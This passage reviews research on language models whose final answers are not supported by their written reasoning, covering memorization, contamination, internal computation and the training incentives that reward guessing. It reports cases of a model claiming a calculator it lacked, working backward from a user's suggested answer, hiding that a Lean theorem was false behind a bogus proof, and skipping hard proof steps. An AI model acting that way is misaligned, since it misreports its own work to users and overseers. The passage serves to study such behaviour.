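The most recent models with a published rate seem to be those that Liu and colleagues tested in quantum field theory, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol from September 2026. Their test has 75 problems with exact formulas as answers. A language model, Claude Opus 5, read each response and gave it one of three labels:

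- faithful, if the final answer follows from the derivation
- unfaithful, if the derivation doesn't support it, for example because two errors cancel, the model changes a sign to match a known result, or it derives one value and presents another
- insufficient derivation, if the response gives only a bare answer, a brief assertion or a recalled formula

Unfaithfulness rates among right answers averaged 7.2% but varied widely by model. Llama models, all from April 2025 or earlier, had rates of roughly 20% to 40%, while several of the strongest models had rates close to zero. Within each model family, the rate fell as accuracy rose.

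This is good evidence that newer models contradict themselves less often on the way to a right answer. It's weaker evidence that they rarely give unsupported answers, because Liu and colleagues didn't count responses with insufficient derivation as unfaithful. They also told the judge to ignore skipped steps that involve no contradiction. A response that gives a correct formula from memory, with no conflicting work, would therefore not count as unfaithful, even though its text doesn't support the answer. The exact values are also uncertain, because the judge agreed with human experts about faithfulness on only 73% of a sample of 60 responses, and so disagreed with them far more often than it found unfaithful reasoning.

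*Right Answer, Wrong Method* (2026) reports very different results for models that are only slightly older. Experts with PhDs labeled 300 solutions by GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro without knowing which model had written them. The share they confirmed as "hacks", the paper's term for reaching an answer by a shortcut, was 45.9% in mathematics, 33.0% in chemistry and 26.5% in physics. (These percentages don't correspond to whole numbers of the roughly 100 solutions in each subject, so they were probably calculated from a smaller set, perhaps only the solutions with right answers.) The paper's corrected estimates for these models in the larger collection that the sample came from are about 37%, 38% and 22%, respectively.

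Progress between model generations probably doesn't explain the whole difference between near zero and over a third. The kind of problem probably matters too. Some of the mathematics problems were IMO-style questions, where a model can sometimes guess the answer from a pattern in small cases, while a central charge or a scattering amplitude is much harder to guess. The definition of an unsupported answer probably also matters, because a solution can take a shortcut without contradicting itself.

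In *Reasoning Jury* (2026), several language models together looked for defects in solutions by Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Super to AIME 2026 problems. Nemotron answered correctly 80% of the time. Its solutions with correct answers had an average of 0.99 defects, of which 0.17 were fatal, while those with wrong answers had an average of 4.86, of which 2.31 were fatal. At most 17% of the solutions with correct answers had a fatal defect, and the share could be lower because one solution can contain several.

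### Why the rates cannot be pooled

These studies can't be averaged into a single rate because they report percentages of different things. *GRACE* (2026), a test of reasoning about a supplied text, reports that 49.5% of traces with at least one unfaithful step still reach the right answer. The 49.6% from Guo and colleagues is instead the share of right answers that have sound reasoning. Converting between the two kinds of percentage requires knowing how common flawed traces are. For example, in a hypothetical set of 1,000 traces, every trace without a flaw gives the right answer. If 100 traces are flawed, about 50 of them reach the right answer at the *GRACE* rate, and 5% of all right answers have flawed reasoning. If 800 are flawed, the share is 66%.

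The studies also treat corrected mistakes differently. *GRACE* counts a trace as flawed even if the model corrects its error. Liu et al. and Arcuschin et al. exclude such cases, which is sensible because a correction in the text can restore support for the answer.

The choice of problems can raise or lower the measured rate. The 32-question set from Mang and colleagues concentrated false positives. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026), a study of physics reasoning, probably filtered some out. It started with 144 questions whose answers allow an exact match, then removed those that needed only factual recall and those with more than one defensible answer, leaving 79. Removing recall questions probably lowered the rate because they are the ones a model can most easily answer correctly without deriving anything.

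Most of these rates exclude wrong answers by design, which is the largest gap in the evidence. Arcuschin and colleagues took the 13 problems on which Claude 3.7 Sonnet had used a confirmed shortcut and generated two new solutions to each. Of the 26 new solutions, 17 contained a shortcut, and counting only right answers would have missed 12 of those 17 because they ended in a wrong answer.

Liu and colleagues found some evidence that stronger models' failures are more often "strong-prior" errors, in which a familiar textbook result overrides the problem's instructions or the model's own derivation. These errors made up 23% of failures among the higher-scoring half of their models, compared with 13% among the rest. Only some of them are unsupported answers, because the category includes both cases in which a model derives the requested result and then boxes a better-known one, and cases in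 which it uses the wrong convention from the start and follows it consistently.

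## Where does the unexplained value come from?

A final answer that doesn't follow from the written steps has four likely sources. The model may have memorized the right answer from its training data. It may have learned to produce a wrong answer that training rewarded. It may compute the answer internally without writing down the steps. Or it may guess, using cues in the problem to narrow the options. These sources can mix, as when a model has partly memorized a value and computes just enough to settle on it.

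### Answers available without any reasoning

Mang and colleagues checked whether the small Qwen model that produced their Miracle Steps could reach the right answers without any derivation. They gave it a direct-answer test, in which a model answers with no written reasoning. They used beam search, which keeps the most probable continuations at each token, to collect 64 candidate answers per problem, then checked whether the right answer was among them.

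The right answer appeared for 33% to 73% of problems, depending on the benchmark. Even the lowest rate is about five times the 6.4% chance that 64 different random picks from the 1,000 possible AIME answers would include the right one. The rate was 83% for problems with a Miracle Step and 63% for problems with other kinds of false positive. Mang and colleagues think the model has probably memorized many of these answers and jumps to them when a derivation fails.

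The gap between 83% and 63% is weaker evidence than it looks. The hand-labeled set has only 21 Miracle Steps. If the 83% comes from those, it might represent 15 of 18 distinct problems, and its 95% confidence interval would run from about 60% to 95%, which includes 63%. Being one of 64 candidates is also a lenient criterion, since an answer ranked 50th would count even though the model would rarely write it. Mang and colleagues describe the link between Miracle Steps and memorization as correlational.

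They argue against two other explanations, that the problems are easy and that the answers are easy to guess. On competition sets such as AIME, the model got fewer than 20% right per attempt even with written reasoning. The answers in OlympiadBench include formulas, functions and sets of numbers, yet the right answer turned up about as often there. But some answers can be easy to guess even when the answer space is large. The sample answers they print include 2, 2n − 2 and f(x) = 1/x, and 64 candidates could cover many of the simple expressions that fit a given question.

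The candidates look like educated guesses. In one AIME 2024 problem, two players take turns removing 1 or 4 tokens from a stack, and whoever takes the last token wins. The task is to count the stack sizes up to 2024 for which the second player can force a win. The answer is 809, about two fifths of the sizes, because the second player wins when the size leaves a remainder of 0 or 2 after division by 5. Mang and colleagues print 13 of the model's candidates, including 1012, 506 and 1518, which are exactly a half, a quarter and three quarters of 2024, and 675 and 1350, which are within 1 of a third and two thirds. The 13 also include 807, 808, 809 and 810.

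In another problem, a triangle's circumscribed circle has radius 13, and the task is to find the product of two sides, which is 468. Of the 13 candidate answers printed for it, 12 are multiples of 13, compared with about one expected among 13 random integers.

Mang and colleagues take the candidates as a sign that the model draws on knowledge of the problem instead of guessing naively. That seems right, but the knowledge could be fairly shallow, such as that the answer is probably a simple fraction of 2024. The lists also don't rule out that the model memorized the answer, because beam search returns 64 candidates even when the model gives one of them nearly all the probability. The probability the model gave to 809 would be more informative than its presence on the list.

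### Test questions in the training data

The case for recall is stronger when the developer can search the training data. For Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic tried to keep test questions out with three filters:

- It removed documents with five or more exact question-and-answer pairs from a test.
- It removed documents that had more than 40% overlap with a test, measured in sequences of 20 consecutive tokens.
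- It removed documents with a canary string, a distinctive marker that test makers add so that developers can find and exclude their material.

Rewording a question can defeat the overlap filter, which looks for matching 20-token sequences. Changing one token in every 20 leaves nothing to match. After the model ended a faulty derivation with the correct answer, 237, Anthropic investigated and found reworded AIME questions, official solutions and model-generated answers still in the training data. The model therefore probably recalled 237, but this isn't proven because the finding concerns AIME questions in general.

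Greenblatt (2025), in *Recent LLMs can use filler tokens or problem repeats*, found evidence of recall without needing access to the training data. He had Opus 4.5 answer competition math problems with no written reasoning. On past AIME problems, past AMC problems and the MATH dataset, it got 80% to 90% right, and its success rate was unrelated to the problems' difficulty. A model that was computing the answers should do worse on harder problems, but difficulty doesn't affect how easily it can recall an answer. On a collection of mostly easy problems that were less likely to have been in its training data, the same model got 45% right, and its success rate fell steadily as difficulty rose. This model could therefore probably have recalled a large share of the answers to well-known competition problems, whatever reasoning it wrote first.

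A direct-answer test gives an upper limit on recall, because the model may compute some of the answers. Anthropic ran such a test with Claude Mythos Preview on BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure facts on the web. With no tools and no separate thinking, the model answered 24.0% of the questions correctly. Some of those responses were long and contained deduction, so Anthropic also looked only at responses of up to 5,000 tokens, where the figure was 15.1%. Anthropic considers this a better upper limit, although 5,000 tokens still allows a lot of reasoning.

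A model can also recall an answer after working out a good one itself. On one SWE-bench software task, Mythos Preview wrote, built and tested its own solution, then seemed to remember and reproduced the exact helper functions from the reference solution.

A model can recall an answer without having seen the test question in training. Opus 4.6, for example, derived a central charge of 2 and then stated the correct formula in λ, which it could have learned from any of several textbooks. Filtering test questions out of the training data would not remove this kind of memory, which is useful for a model to have.

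### A wrong answer that training rewarded

Memory can also override a derivation that has succeeded. During training, Claude Opus 4.6 worked on a geometry problem that asked for the area S of a triangle. It reached

−(1/2)S = −12

so S = 24. Anthropic published parts of what followed. The model wrote S = 48 with a check mark next to it, multiplied −12 by −2 to get 24, and then announced a final answer of 48. It noticed the mistake and wrote, "I keep writing 48 by accident." Each attempt to correct itself ended in 48 again or was soon followed by it. It declared that a demon had possessed it, and that it would type 48 because its fingers were clearly possessed. In the response to the user, it multiplied both sides by −2, correctly got S = 24, and boxed 48 on the next line.

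Anthropic calls this behavior answer thrashing. The model derived 24 correctly and identified the derivation as correct, so the final 48 isn't a terminal guess. The response alone shows only a sound two-line calculation of 24 followed by an unexplained 48.

Anthropic identified the cause in this case: the reference answer used in training was wrong, so the model had earned more reward for 48 than for 24. Anthropic doesn't describe its scoring formula, but under the one DeepSeek used for R1-Zero, if one of 16 outputs ended in 48 and the rest in 24, the output ending in 48 would score about +3.9 and each of the others about −0.3. No valid derivation leads to 48, so this kind of training favors anything that produces 48 regardless of the derivation, such as a direct link from the problem to the number.

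To look for such a link, Anthropic used an attribution graph, which maps the internal steps that led a model to a particular token. Because a network's activity is a long list of numbers that means little to a human reader, *Circuit Tracing* replaces parts of the network with a more interpretable component trained to approximate them. This component's activity breaks down into features, patterns that researchers can label by looking at the text that activates them and the tokens they make more likely. The graph records how much each feature contributed to later ones, so a researcher can trace the contributions back from the answer.

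Anthropic traced the answer 48 back to a "say 48" feature that was already active while the model was reading the problem. The model was therefore inclined toward 48 before it had written any reasoning. Anthropic also used an activation oracle, which is a language model trained to describe another model's internal activity in words. Applied to one token of the problem, it produced descriptions such as "the standard answer is 48".

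Either tool could mislead by itself, because the graph describes an approximation of the network and an oracle can produce a plausible but inaccurate description. But both results agree with the wrong reference answer, which Anthropic could confirm from its records. That makes this the best-documented explanation of an unsupported answer so far.

The explanation doesn't cover every case of thrashing. Anthropic later saw Mythos Preview thrash over variable names in code, where there is no answer to mislabel, and concluded that memorized sequences in general can cause it. Anthropic estimates that thrashing occurs in roughly 0.01% of Mythos Preview's training transcripts, about 70% less often than for Opus 4.6. Mythos Preview usually recovers, but occasionally it returns an empty answer. Anthropic doesn't expect users to notice thrashing in ordinary use.

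### How much mathematics a model can do without writing

If models could do very little arithmetic internally, a correct answer after a broken derivation would nearly always be a memory or a lucky guess. Recent models can do a fair amount. Greenblatt generated 3,000 arithmetic problems with five to seven operations on integers from −99 to 99. One of them is

(77 − (−56)) − (−65 − (((−35 × 23) // 30) × −68))

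where // means dividing and rounding down. The multiplication gives −805, the division −27, and the next multiplication 1,836. The second large bracket is then −1,901, the first is 133, and the answer is 2,034. A computer generated these problems at random, so a model is very unlikely to have seen any of them before.

In each prompt, Greenblatt included ten solved examples and told the model to give only a number. For Anthropic's models, he also started the response with "Answer:", so the next token had to begin the answer. He then repeated the test with the problem stated several times.

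| Model | Arithmetic, stated once | Arithmetic, stated 10 times |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 53.2% | 68.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 46.8% | 59.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 28.3% | 36.7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 25.0% | 33.3% |
| GPT-4.1 | 15.8% | 14.2% |
| GPT-3.5 | 6.7% | 6.8% |

These models are about a year old or older, and the trend suggests that current ones can do more. A separate set of experiments, *preliminary explorations on latent side task uplift*, had similar results. Without written reasoning, Opus 4.5 was right half the time on problems with about 5.2 operations, Sonnet 4 and GPT-5.2 on problems with about 3.8, and GPT-4.1 on problems with about 3.1.

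The ability extends to word problems. The less exposed collection on which Opus 4.5 scored 45% has 907 problems, mostly from a US middle school contest and Hungarian high school competitions. The score rose to 51% when Greenblatt stated each problem five times. In that setting, Opus 4.5 correctly answered how many ways police can handcuff an octopus's eight tentacles in pairs (7 × 5 × 3 = 105). It gave a wrong answer when asked how many three-digit palindromes are multiples of 11 (there are 8). Written reasoning still helps a great deal, as Opus 4.5 solved 90.6% of the collection with up to 12,000 tokens of it.

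Some operations are harder for models to do internally than others. *Efficient numeracy in language models through single-token number embeddings* (2025) found that models with little or no reasoning did very well at addition and averages but poorly at multiplication, division and powers. No model without reasoning scored above 60% on those harder operations by the paper's accuracy measure. Greenblatt's problems also include multiplication and division, but their starting numbers have at most two digits, which probably explains some of the difference in results.

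The 237 is within reach of this kind of computation. The route from 27903/32768 would require large divisions, but there is a shorter one. The subsets with no multiple of 5² are 2¹⁰ of 2¹⁵, or 1/32 of the total. Those with no multiple of 3⁴ are 1/8, and those with neither are 1/128. The probability is therefore

1 − 1/32 − 1/8 + 1/128 = (128 − 4 − 16 + 1)/128 = 109/128

and adding 109 to 128 gives 237. Apart from finding the three fractions, that takes four additions and subtractions of small numbers. Opus 4.5 could plausibly have done this internally, although the leftover AIME material makes recall the better explanation.

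A failed derivation might help a model compute the answer. Greenblatt found that Opus 4.5 improved from 45% to about 51% on the word problems when he put irrelevant text between the problem and the answer. Counting from 1 to 300, rows of dots and 300 words of placeholder Latin all had about the same effect. The network runs for every token in its input, so extra text lets it do more computation even if the text contains nothing useful. Pages of failed algebra could work in the same way, although nobody seems to have tested that directly. Irrelevant text does not always help, since a count from 1 to 100 lowered Gemini 3 Pro's score on the arithmetic problems from 53.2% to 31.8%.

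The small Qwen model's Miracle Steps are less likely to come from unwritten computation than from memory, narrowed guesses or both. Much larger models from 2024, such as GPT-4o, got only about 15% of the arithmetic problems right, so a model with 4 billion parameters probably couldn't work out many competition answers internally.

### Bluffing and working backward

A model may state a value for a calculation it cannot do internally. Interpretability researchers used attribution graphs to compare three pieces of reasoning by Claude 3.5 Haiku. In one, the model needed the square root of 0.64. The graph showed that it computed the square root of 64, which is 8, and used the result, so the written reasoning matched the computation.

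In another case, the problem required the cosine of 23423, which the model could not compute directly. It wrote that it had used a calculator, although it had none, and gave a value. The researchers found no sign of a real calculation in the graph. They called this bullshitting, in the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's sense of making a claim without regard for its truth.

A bluffed answer can still draw on some knowledge. The researchers point out that cosines of random angles cluster near 1 and −1. About 29% of angles have a cosine above 0.9 or below −0.9, though those ranges make up only 10% of the interval from −1 to 1. A model that had learned this pattern could favor digits that are more likely to be right without doing any trigonometry. The researchers caution that their method misses part of the computation, so they can't be sure the model was only guessing.

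In the third piece of reasoning, the model had to multiply the same cosine by 5, and the user claimed to have worked out by hand that the answer was 4. The model wrote that the cosine was about 0.8. In the graph, the 0.8 came from dividing the user's 4 by 5, the number the model was about to multiply by. When the researchers suppressed the features for 4, 5 or dividing by 5, the model moved away from 0.8. When they changed the suggested answer, the model produced reasoning that led to the new one. Changing the suggested answer had no lasting effect on the square root problem, where the model always ended on the right answer.

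The real cosine is about 0.755, and five times that is about 3.8. The model's intermediate value of 0.8 was wrong, but the final answer followed from the written steps, since 0.8 × 5 = 4. The model had the answer first and made up a step to fit it.

A memorized answer could shape a derivation in the same way. If a model has memorized 237 and can generate steps that lead to it, it may write a solution with no visible gap. Unsupported answers would then reveal only the cases in which the model failed to connect its steps to the memorized value.

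### Changing a number to separate the sources

A remembered answer should stay the same when someone changes a number in the problem, while a computed answer should change to match. The divisor problem suits this test because a small edit gives a new answer at about the same difficulty. Replace 2025 with 675, which is 3³ × 5². It has 12 divisors, so there are 2¹² = 4,096 subsets. Of the 12 divisors, 9 are not multiples of 3³, 8 are not multiples of 5², and 6 are multiples of neither. The number of qualifying subsets is

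4,096 − 512 − 256 + 64 = 3,392

The probability is 3,392/4,096 = 53/64, so the correct answer is 53 + 64 = 117. If the model again subtracts 1 for the empty set, it gets 3,391/4,096, which doesn't simplify, so the written steps lead to 3,391 + 4,096 = 7,487.

| Final answer for 675 | Written derivation | Most likely explanation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 237 | Any | The model recalls the answer to the original problem |
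| 117 | Faulty | It computes the answer without writing the steps |
| 7,487 | Includes the extra subtraction | The answer follows from the faulty steps |
| Different values on different attempts | Faulty | It guesses |

A correct 117 after a sound derivation would not help, because the derivation would explain it. A single response would be weak evidence, so a researcher would need to sample many responses and use several replacement numbers.

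Some replacements for 2025 are useless by themselves because they have the same answer. One is 144, which is 2⁴ × 3², since the count depends only on the exponents in the factorization. But 144 would make a good control because the counting is identical. If a model often gives 237 after a faulty derivation for 2025 but rarely does for 144, it is probably relying on memory of the original question.

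The test can't rule out memorization, because a model can remember a method as well as an answer. If Opus 4.5 learned the official solution, it could apply the same steps internally to 675 and write 117. That would count as unwritten computation, but it would depend heavily on contaminated data.

The test also can't show whether a model memorized the number from a document or learned it from a wrong training reward. Suppose someone changed the triangle problem so that the equation became −(1/2)S = −15 and the area became 30. A model that still boxed 48 would be repeating a learned number, but that number could have come from a mistaken solution on a website or from a wrong reward. Someone would need the training records to tell which.

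No published study seems to have run this test on the divisor problem. The nearest equivalent is Anthropic's check on CharXiv Reasoning, a set of questions about scientific charts. Most of the question-and-answer pairs were in Mythos Preview's training data. Anthropic rewrote 100 questions to change the answers but keep the difficulty about the same, for example by asking for the second-lowest series on a chart instead of the second-highest. Mythos Preview, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 Pro all scored higher on the rewritten questions than on the originals. If they had mainly been recalling answers, their scores should have dropped. Having an answer in the training data therefore doesn't mean a model will use it.

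That check compared total scores, so it could miss recall on a handful of questions. A more direct measure would be how often a model's wrong answer to a rewritten question matches the right answer to the original. The approach also requires questions that are easy to change. Anthropic found too few of them in MMMU-Pro, another test whose images were in the training data, and left that test out of its results.

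## Why do models state an answer instead of saying the derivation failed?

A model that has a remembered or half-computed value could still write that it was unable to derive the answer. Most tests don't reward that admission, because they score it the same as a wrong answer. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, most of them at OpenAI, argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) that this scoring is a main reason models keep stating confident falsehoods. They compare a model to a student taking an exam with no deduction for wrong answers, who does best by answering every question.

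### What a guess is worth

Suppose a right answer scores 1 and anything else, including "I could not derive this", scores 0. A guess with a 5% chance of being right then averages 0.05 points, which is more than an admission scores. If a wrong answer scores −1 and an admission still scores 0, the same guess averages 0.05 − 0.95 = −0.90 points, so the admission is better.

More generally, if a wrong answer loses k points, a guess with probability p of being right has an expected score of p − (1 − p)k, which is positive only when p > k/(1 + k). To make guessing worthwhile only above some confidence t, the penalty has to be t/(1 − t).

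| Penalty for a wrong answer | Guessing pays above |
| --- | --- |
| 0 | 0% |
| 1/19 | 5% |
| 1 | 50% |
| 3 | 75% |
| 9 | 90% |

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* proposes stating a confidence threshold and the penalty for a wrong answer in each question, so that the model can decline when its confidence is below the threshold. (The paper gives a penalty of 2 for a 75% threshold, but its formula gives 3.) Kalai and colleagues make a similar proposal in a later *Nature* article, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (2026).

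When wrong answers carry no penalty, abstaining is never the best response, whatever the model believes about the answer. An abstention always scores 0, but some response is correct, so at least one response has a nonzero chance of scoring 1.

Kalai and colleagues found that nine of ten popular benchmarks give no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, uses a 10-point rubric under which "I don't know" may still score lower than a fair answer containing false claims. Two of the nine, MATH and Omni-MATH, consist of mathematics problems and are graded by a language model, which may occasionally mark a wrong bluff as correct.

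*The Missing "I Don't Know"* (2026) finds the same scoring in four older benchmarks. It adds that even a blind guess raises the expected score on a multiple-choice test, but a guess on an open-answer question does so only if the model has some information about the answer. A failed derivation often provides some. A random AIME answer earns 0.001 points on average, but a model that has narrowed the answer to ten equally likely candidates earns an average of 0.1 by guessing one of them.

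### How an outcome reward teaches guessing

An outcome reward usually follows the same rule as a benchmark score, but training on the reward changes the model. For example, suppose a model is trained with the scoring formula DeepSeek used for R1-Zero, without the format reward, and all 16 of its derivations for a problem fail. The model admits this in eight outputs and guesses in the other eight, and one guess is right.

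| Output | Training score if a wrong answer earns 0 | Training score if a wrong answer earns −1 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Right guess (1 output) | +3.9 | +2.3 |
| Wrong guess (7 outputs) | −0.3 | −1.0 |
| Admission of failure (8 outputs) | −0.3 | +0.6 |
| Average for all 8 guesses | +0.3 | −0.6 |

Under the ordinary reward, training makes guessing more likely and admissions less likely, even though seven of the eight guesses were wrong. The penalty reverses this. If none of the 16 outputs gives the correct answer, they all get the same ordinary reward and the model learns nothing from the group, so an admission never does better than average under that reward.

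The score applies to the whole output, so training reinforces the failed algebra, the jump and the boxed value together, as strongly as it would reinforce a sound derivation. Mang and colleagues conclude that outcome-based training strengthens the shortcut to a recalled answer instead of correcting it.

Training on human preferences may also encourage models to state an answer. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) notes that human raters often prefer confident, fluent answers to hedged ones. A reward model trained to predict their ratings scores confident, fluent answers higher, and the language model then learns to produce them. This could affect even questions that have no reference answer.

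### How much the incentive explains

The arithmetic shows that models are rewarded for guessing, but not how much of their guessing that reward causes. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) notes that Kalai and colleagues name two contributors, a model's inability to retrieve a fact and its reward for not abstaining, but do not separate them experimentally. Its experiment compares requests that have an obscure but real answer with requests that have none. The model should be about equally unable to answer either kind, but the honest response differs. Both contributors are also involved in failed derivations, where inability explains why the algebra breaks down and the incentive can help explain only what the model writes next.

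*Incentives or Ontology?* (2025) rejects the incentive explanation more thoroughly. It argues that a language model has no mechanism for detecting that a statement lacks a basis. If so, rewarding abstention would only teach the model another pattern of words, with no way to tell when to use it. Kalai and colleagues had already answered the related claim that hallucination is inevitable. Their counterexample is a simple system with a database of questions and a calculator, which says "I don't know" to everything else. This proves that such a system is possible, but not that anyone can train a general-purpose model to behave like it.

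The objection is weaker for derivations than for facts, because the evidence of failure is often in the text. A model that has just written "ANOTHER TAUTOLOGY!!" doesn't need an internal signal of whether it has the answer to report that it is stuck.

Current models also differ in how often they decline to answer. The benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis asks models factual questions and reports how often each model guessed instead of declining, as a share of the questions it didn't answer correctly. In autumn 2026 this share varied widely among the leading models, which a limit common to all language models wouldn't by itself explain. But a model asked for an obscure date hasn't written a failed derivation, so its guessing rate on factual questions is a poor guide to how often it makes terminal guesses.

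A model can become more accurate without guessing less, since attempting more questions usually produces more right answers and more wrong ones. Anthropic reports in its 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5 that the model was more accurate overall than Opus 4.8 but hallucinated factual claims slightly more. Anthropic also found a "surprising number of cases" in which Opus 5 confidently stated an answer it was unsure of.

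### Answer formats and token limits

A required answer format may also make a model more likely to state an answer. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to respond with a day and month if it knew. In three attempts, it gave three different dates, all wrong. The instruction allowed the model to decline, but it described only how to give a date. This is at most weak evidence that the format had an effect, because nobody asked the same question without it for comparison.

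The answer box used in training has a similar effect. If the grading program reads only the box, the model scores 0 whether it admits failure outside the box and leaves the box empty, or writes the admission inside, where it won't match the reference. The "Answer:" prefix in some of Greenblatt's tests made it even harder for the model to decline.

A required answer format can also lead a model to guess by preventing it from working out the answer. When Kalai and colleagues asked how many Ds are in DEEPSEEK and requested only a number, DeepSeek-V3 answered 2 or 3 in ten trials. DeepSeek-R1, which spells the word out letter by letter in its chain of thought, reliably counts one D. R1 is a different model, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the format.

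Token limits should also encourage models to guess at a final answer on problems that need long derivations. Mang and colleagues, for example, trained their outcome-reward model with a maximum output of 4,096 tokens. An output that reaches such a limit in the middle of a derivation contains no final answer and receives no reward, so a model does better by stating its best guess before the limit. No published experiment seems to have varied either the format or the token limit and counted the unsupported answers, so the size of both effects is unknown.

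### Failures concealed and failures admitted

In its system card for Claude Opus 4 (May 2025), Anthropic describes a training episode that accidentally set the model an impossible task. The model had to prove, in the proof-checking language Lean, that all real numbers x, y and z satisfy

6(xy + yz + zx) ≤ (x + y + z)(x + y + z + √(3(x² + y² + z²)))

The inequality is false. When all three numbers are −1, the left side is 18. On the right, the sum is −3 and the square root is 3, so the product is −3 × 0 = 0. The inequality does hold whenever x + y + z is at least zero, so the original problem was probably about positive numbers and someone left out that restriction.

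In its thinking, the model found this counterexample and wrote that it was "absolutely certain the theorem is false now." It considered giving the user the counterexample, but kept returning to the user's request for a proof. It also considered using *sorry*, a Lean keyword that accepts a statement without proof, and adding a comment that the theorem appeared to be false. It then dropped the comment, reasoning that the user might not like it. The response contained a plausible-looking proof attempt and didn't disclose that the theorem was false.

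The guessing arithmetic explains only part of this. Lean checks every step, so a proof of a false theorem should have no chance of passing. If the reward depended only on whether Lean accepted the proof, the bogus proof and an honest admission would both have earned nothing, so the reward would have favored neither. A model that had learned to always submit something when training on provable theorems might well do the same here. In the trace, the model mentions the user's request and apparent confidence, but the reason a model writes down isn't necessarily what caused its behavior.

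Models also hide gaps in less obvious ways. *QED* (An, Ye and colleagues, 2026) tested coding agents from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google on research-level proofs. The models often identified the hard step but skipped it with "clearly" or "it is straightforward to verify", while proving routine lemmas in unnecessary detail. Sometimes they changed the problem by altering a quantifier, strengthening an assumption or presenting a proof of a special case as a proof of the full theorem. The resulting proof can be valid but prove the wrong statement, which is harder to notice than an error in the proof itself.

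Models do sometimes report that they have failed. Huang (2026), in *Autonomous disproofs of the sum-product conjecture over ℝ with GPT-5.5 Pro*, ran eight trials on a result that mathematicians had only just proved, that the sum-product conjecture is false for real numbers. The conjecture held that for any finite set of numbers A, at least one of two sets, the sums of two elements of A or the products of two elements of A, must have nearly |A|² members. OpenAI had released GPT-5.5 Pro before the first public proof appeared, and Huang turned off web search, so the model couldn't have copied a proof.

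In each trial, the model planned a proof, wrote it, then reviewed and rewrote it. Seven of the eight trials ended in correct proofs. In the other, the initial plan went in the wrong direction and the model never recovered. It used 56,400 reasoning tokens in the review stage, compared with an average of 17,400 in the successful trials, and the proof still had a gap. The model then stressed that the argument was incomplete and said what was missing, even though the last prompt had asked for a complete and rigorous proof.

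Huang's prompts made this easier. In the first, Huang asked the model to state every remaining gap precisely, and in the last, Huang also asked it to look for errors and gaps. The task also had no short answer to guess. One failed trial can't establish how often GPT-5.5 Pro would report gaps this openly, and the contrast with Claude Opus 4 could come from the prompts as much as from a year of progress.

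### Rewarding abstention

Developers can change the incentive by rewarding "I don't know". If a right answer scores 1, a wrong answer 0 and an abstention 0.3, guessing has a higher expected reward than abstaining only when the chance of being right is above 30%. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) adds an abstention reward to training with outcome rewards. Moderate rewards for abstaining significantly reduced wrong answers without a severe loss of accuracy, particularly in larger models. Raising this reward also increases the incentive to abstain on problems that the model might have solved.

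This work may not fully carry over to derivations. *I-CALM* (2026), another paper on abstention, notes that much existing research covers questions that a model ideally shouldn't answer, because they are unanswerable or underspecified. When a derivation fails, the problem has an answer that the model hasn't reached. A model could therefore learn to decline unanswerable or underspecified questions and still guess at hard integrals.

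Rewards for abstaining and penalties for wrong answers also do not discourage one kind of unsupported answer. Suppose a model recalls 237 with 95% confidence after its derivation has gone wrong. Even if a wrong answer loses 9 points, stating 237 has an expected score of 0.95 − 0.05 × 9 = 0.50, so it is still better than abstaining. These incentives favor answers that are probably right, whether or not the written reasoning supports them. Discouraging unsupported answers of this kind requires a reward that also depends on the reasoning.

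### Rewarding the whole solution

Mang and colleagues built such a reward, called the Rubric Reward Model. Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote a rubric for each training problem, with criteria targeting known kinds of false positive. A rubric might require the solution to check that a divisor isn't zero, to prove a pattern instead of testing a few cases, or to connect each step explicitly to the next. Each rubric was meant to accept any valid method. Gemini then used the rubrics to score sample solutions from 0 to 10, and Mang and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, to predict those scores.

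The resulting scorer reads the problem, the rubric and the whole solution, then writes an analysis and gives a score, which is used as the reward. Mang and colleagues trained one copy of Qwen with this reward and another with an ordinary outcome reward, keeping other settings the same.

| Measure | Outcome reward | Rubric reward |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AIME 2024 problems with a right answer and sound reasoning in at least one of 1,024 attempts (Verified Pass@1024) | 26.7% | 62.6% |
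| AIME 2024 problems with right answers but never sound reasoning | 31.2% | 21.3% |
| Miracle Steps | 175 | 50 |
| Neglected preconditions | 232 | 113 |
| Unverified assumptions | 213 | 167 |
| Errors that don't affect the answer | 67 | 118 |

Miracle Steps fell by 71%, the largest of these reductions. This makes sense because a scorer can easily spot a sudden jump, while an outcome reward can't distinguish it from real work. Harmless errors became more common, which Mang and colleagues attribute to longer and more detailed solutions that give the model more chances to make mistakes. Longer responses were somewhat less likely to pass verification.

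The scorer is unreliable. Of the solutions it gave 10 out of 10, 17.6% were false positives, compared with 98.2% of those it gave 0. A model trained long enough against such a scorer might learn to produce errors the scorer misses, especially because Mang and colleagues kept the scorer fixed while the model changed. Gemini wrote the rubrics, supplied the scores and judged the final results, although a human check found no sign that it favored the rubric-trained model. Mang and colleagues acknowledge that they can't separate the benefit of rubrics from that of learning from a stronger model. The experiments cover only mathematics, and the method needs a model that can already solve the problems well enough to write a good rubric.

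These results also don't show that the model became more likely to say when a derivation has failed. Miracle Steps could have fallen because the model derived more answers properly, because it more often stopped and said it was stuck, or because its jumps became less obvious. The higher verified rate is good evidence for the first explanation, but little evidence of what the model does when it is stuck.

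Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?*, measured support directly while models trained on outcome rewards. They had OpenAI's o3 grade each response on a three-level scale:

- 1 if the reasoning is a coherent derivation that would lead to the stated answer, allowing minor slips
- 0.5 if it moves toward the answer but has major gaps, unjustified leaps or serious errors
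- 0 if the answer contradicts the reasoning or appears as an unsupported guess

The instructions told o3 to ignore whether the answer was right, so the scale comes close to the definition of support used here.

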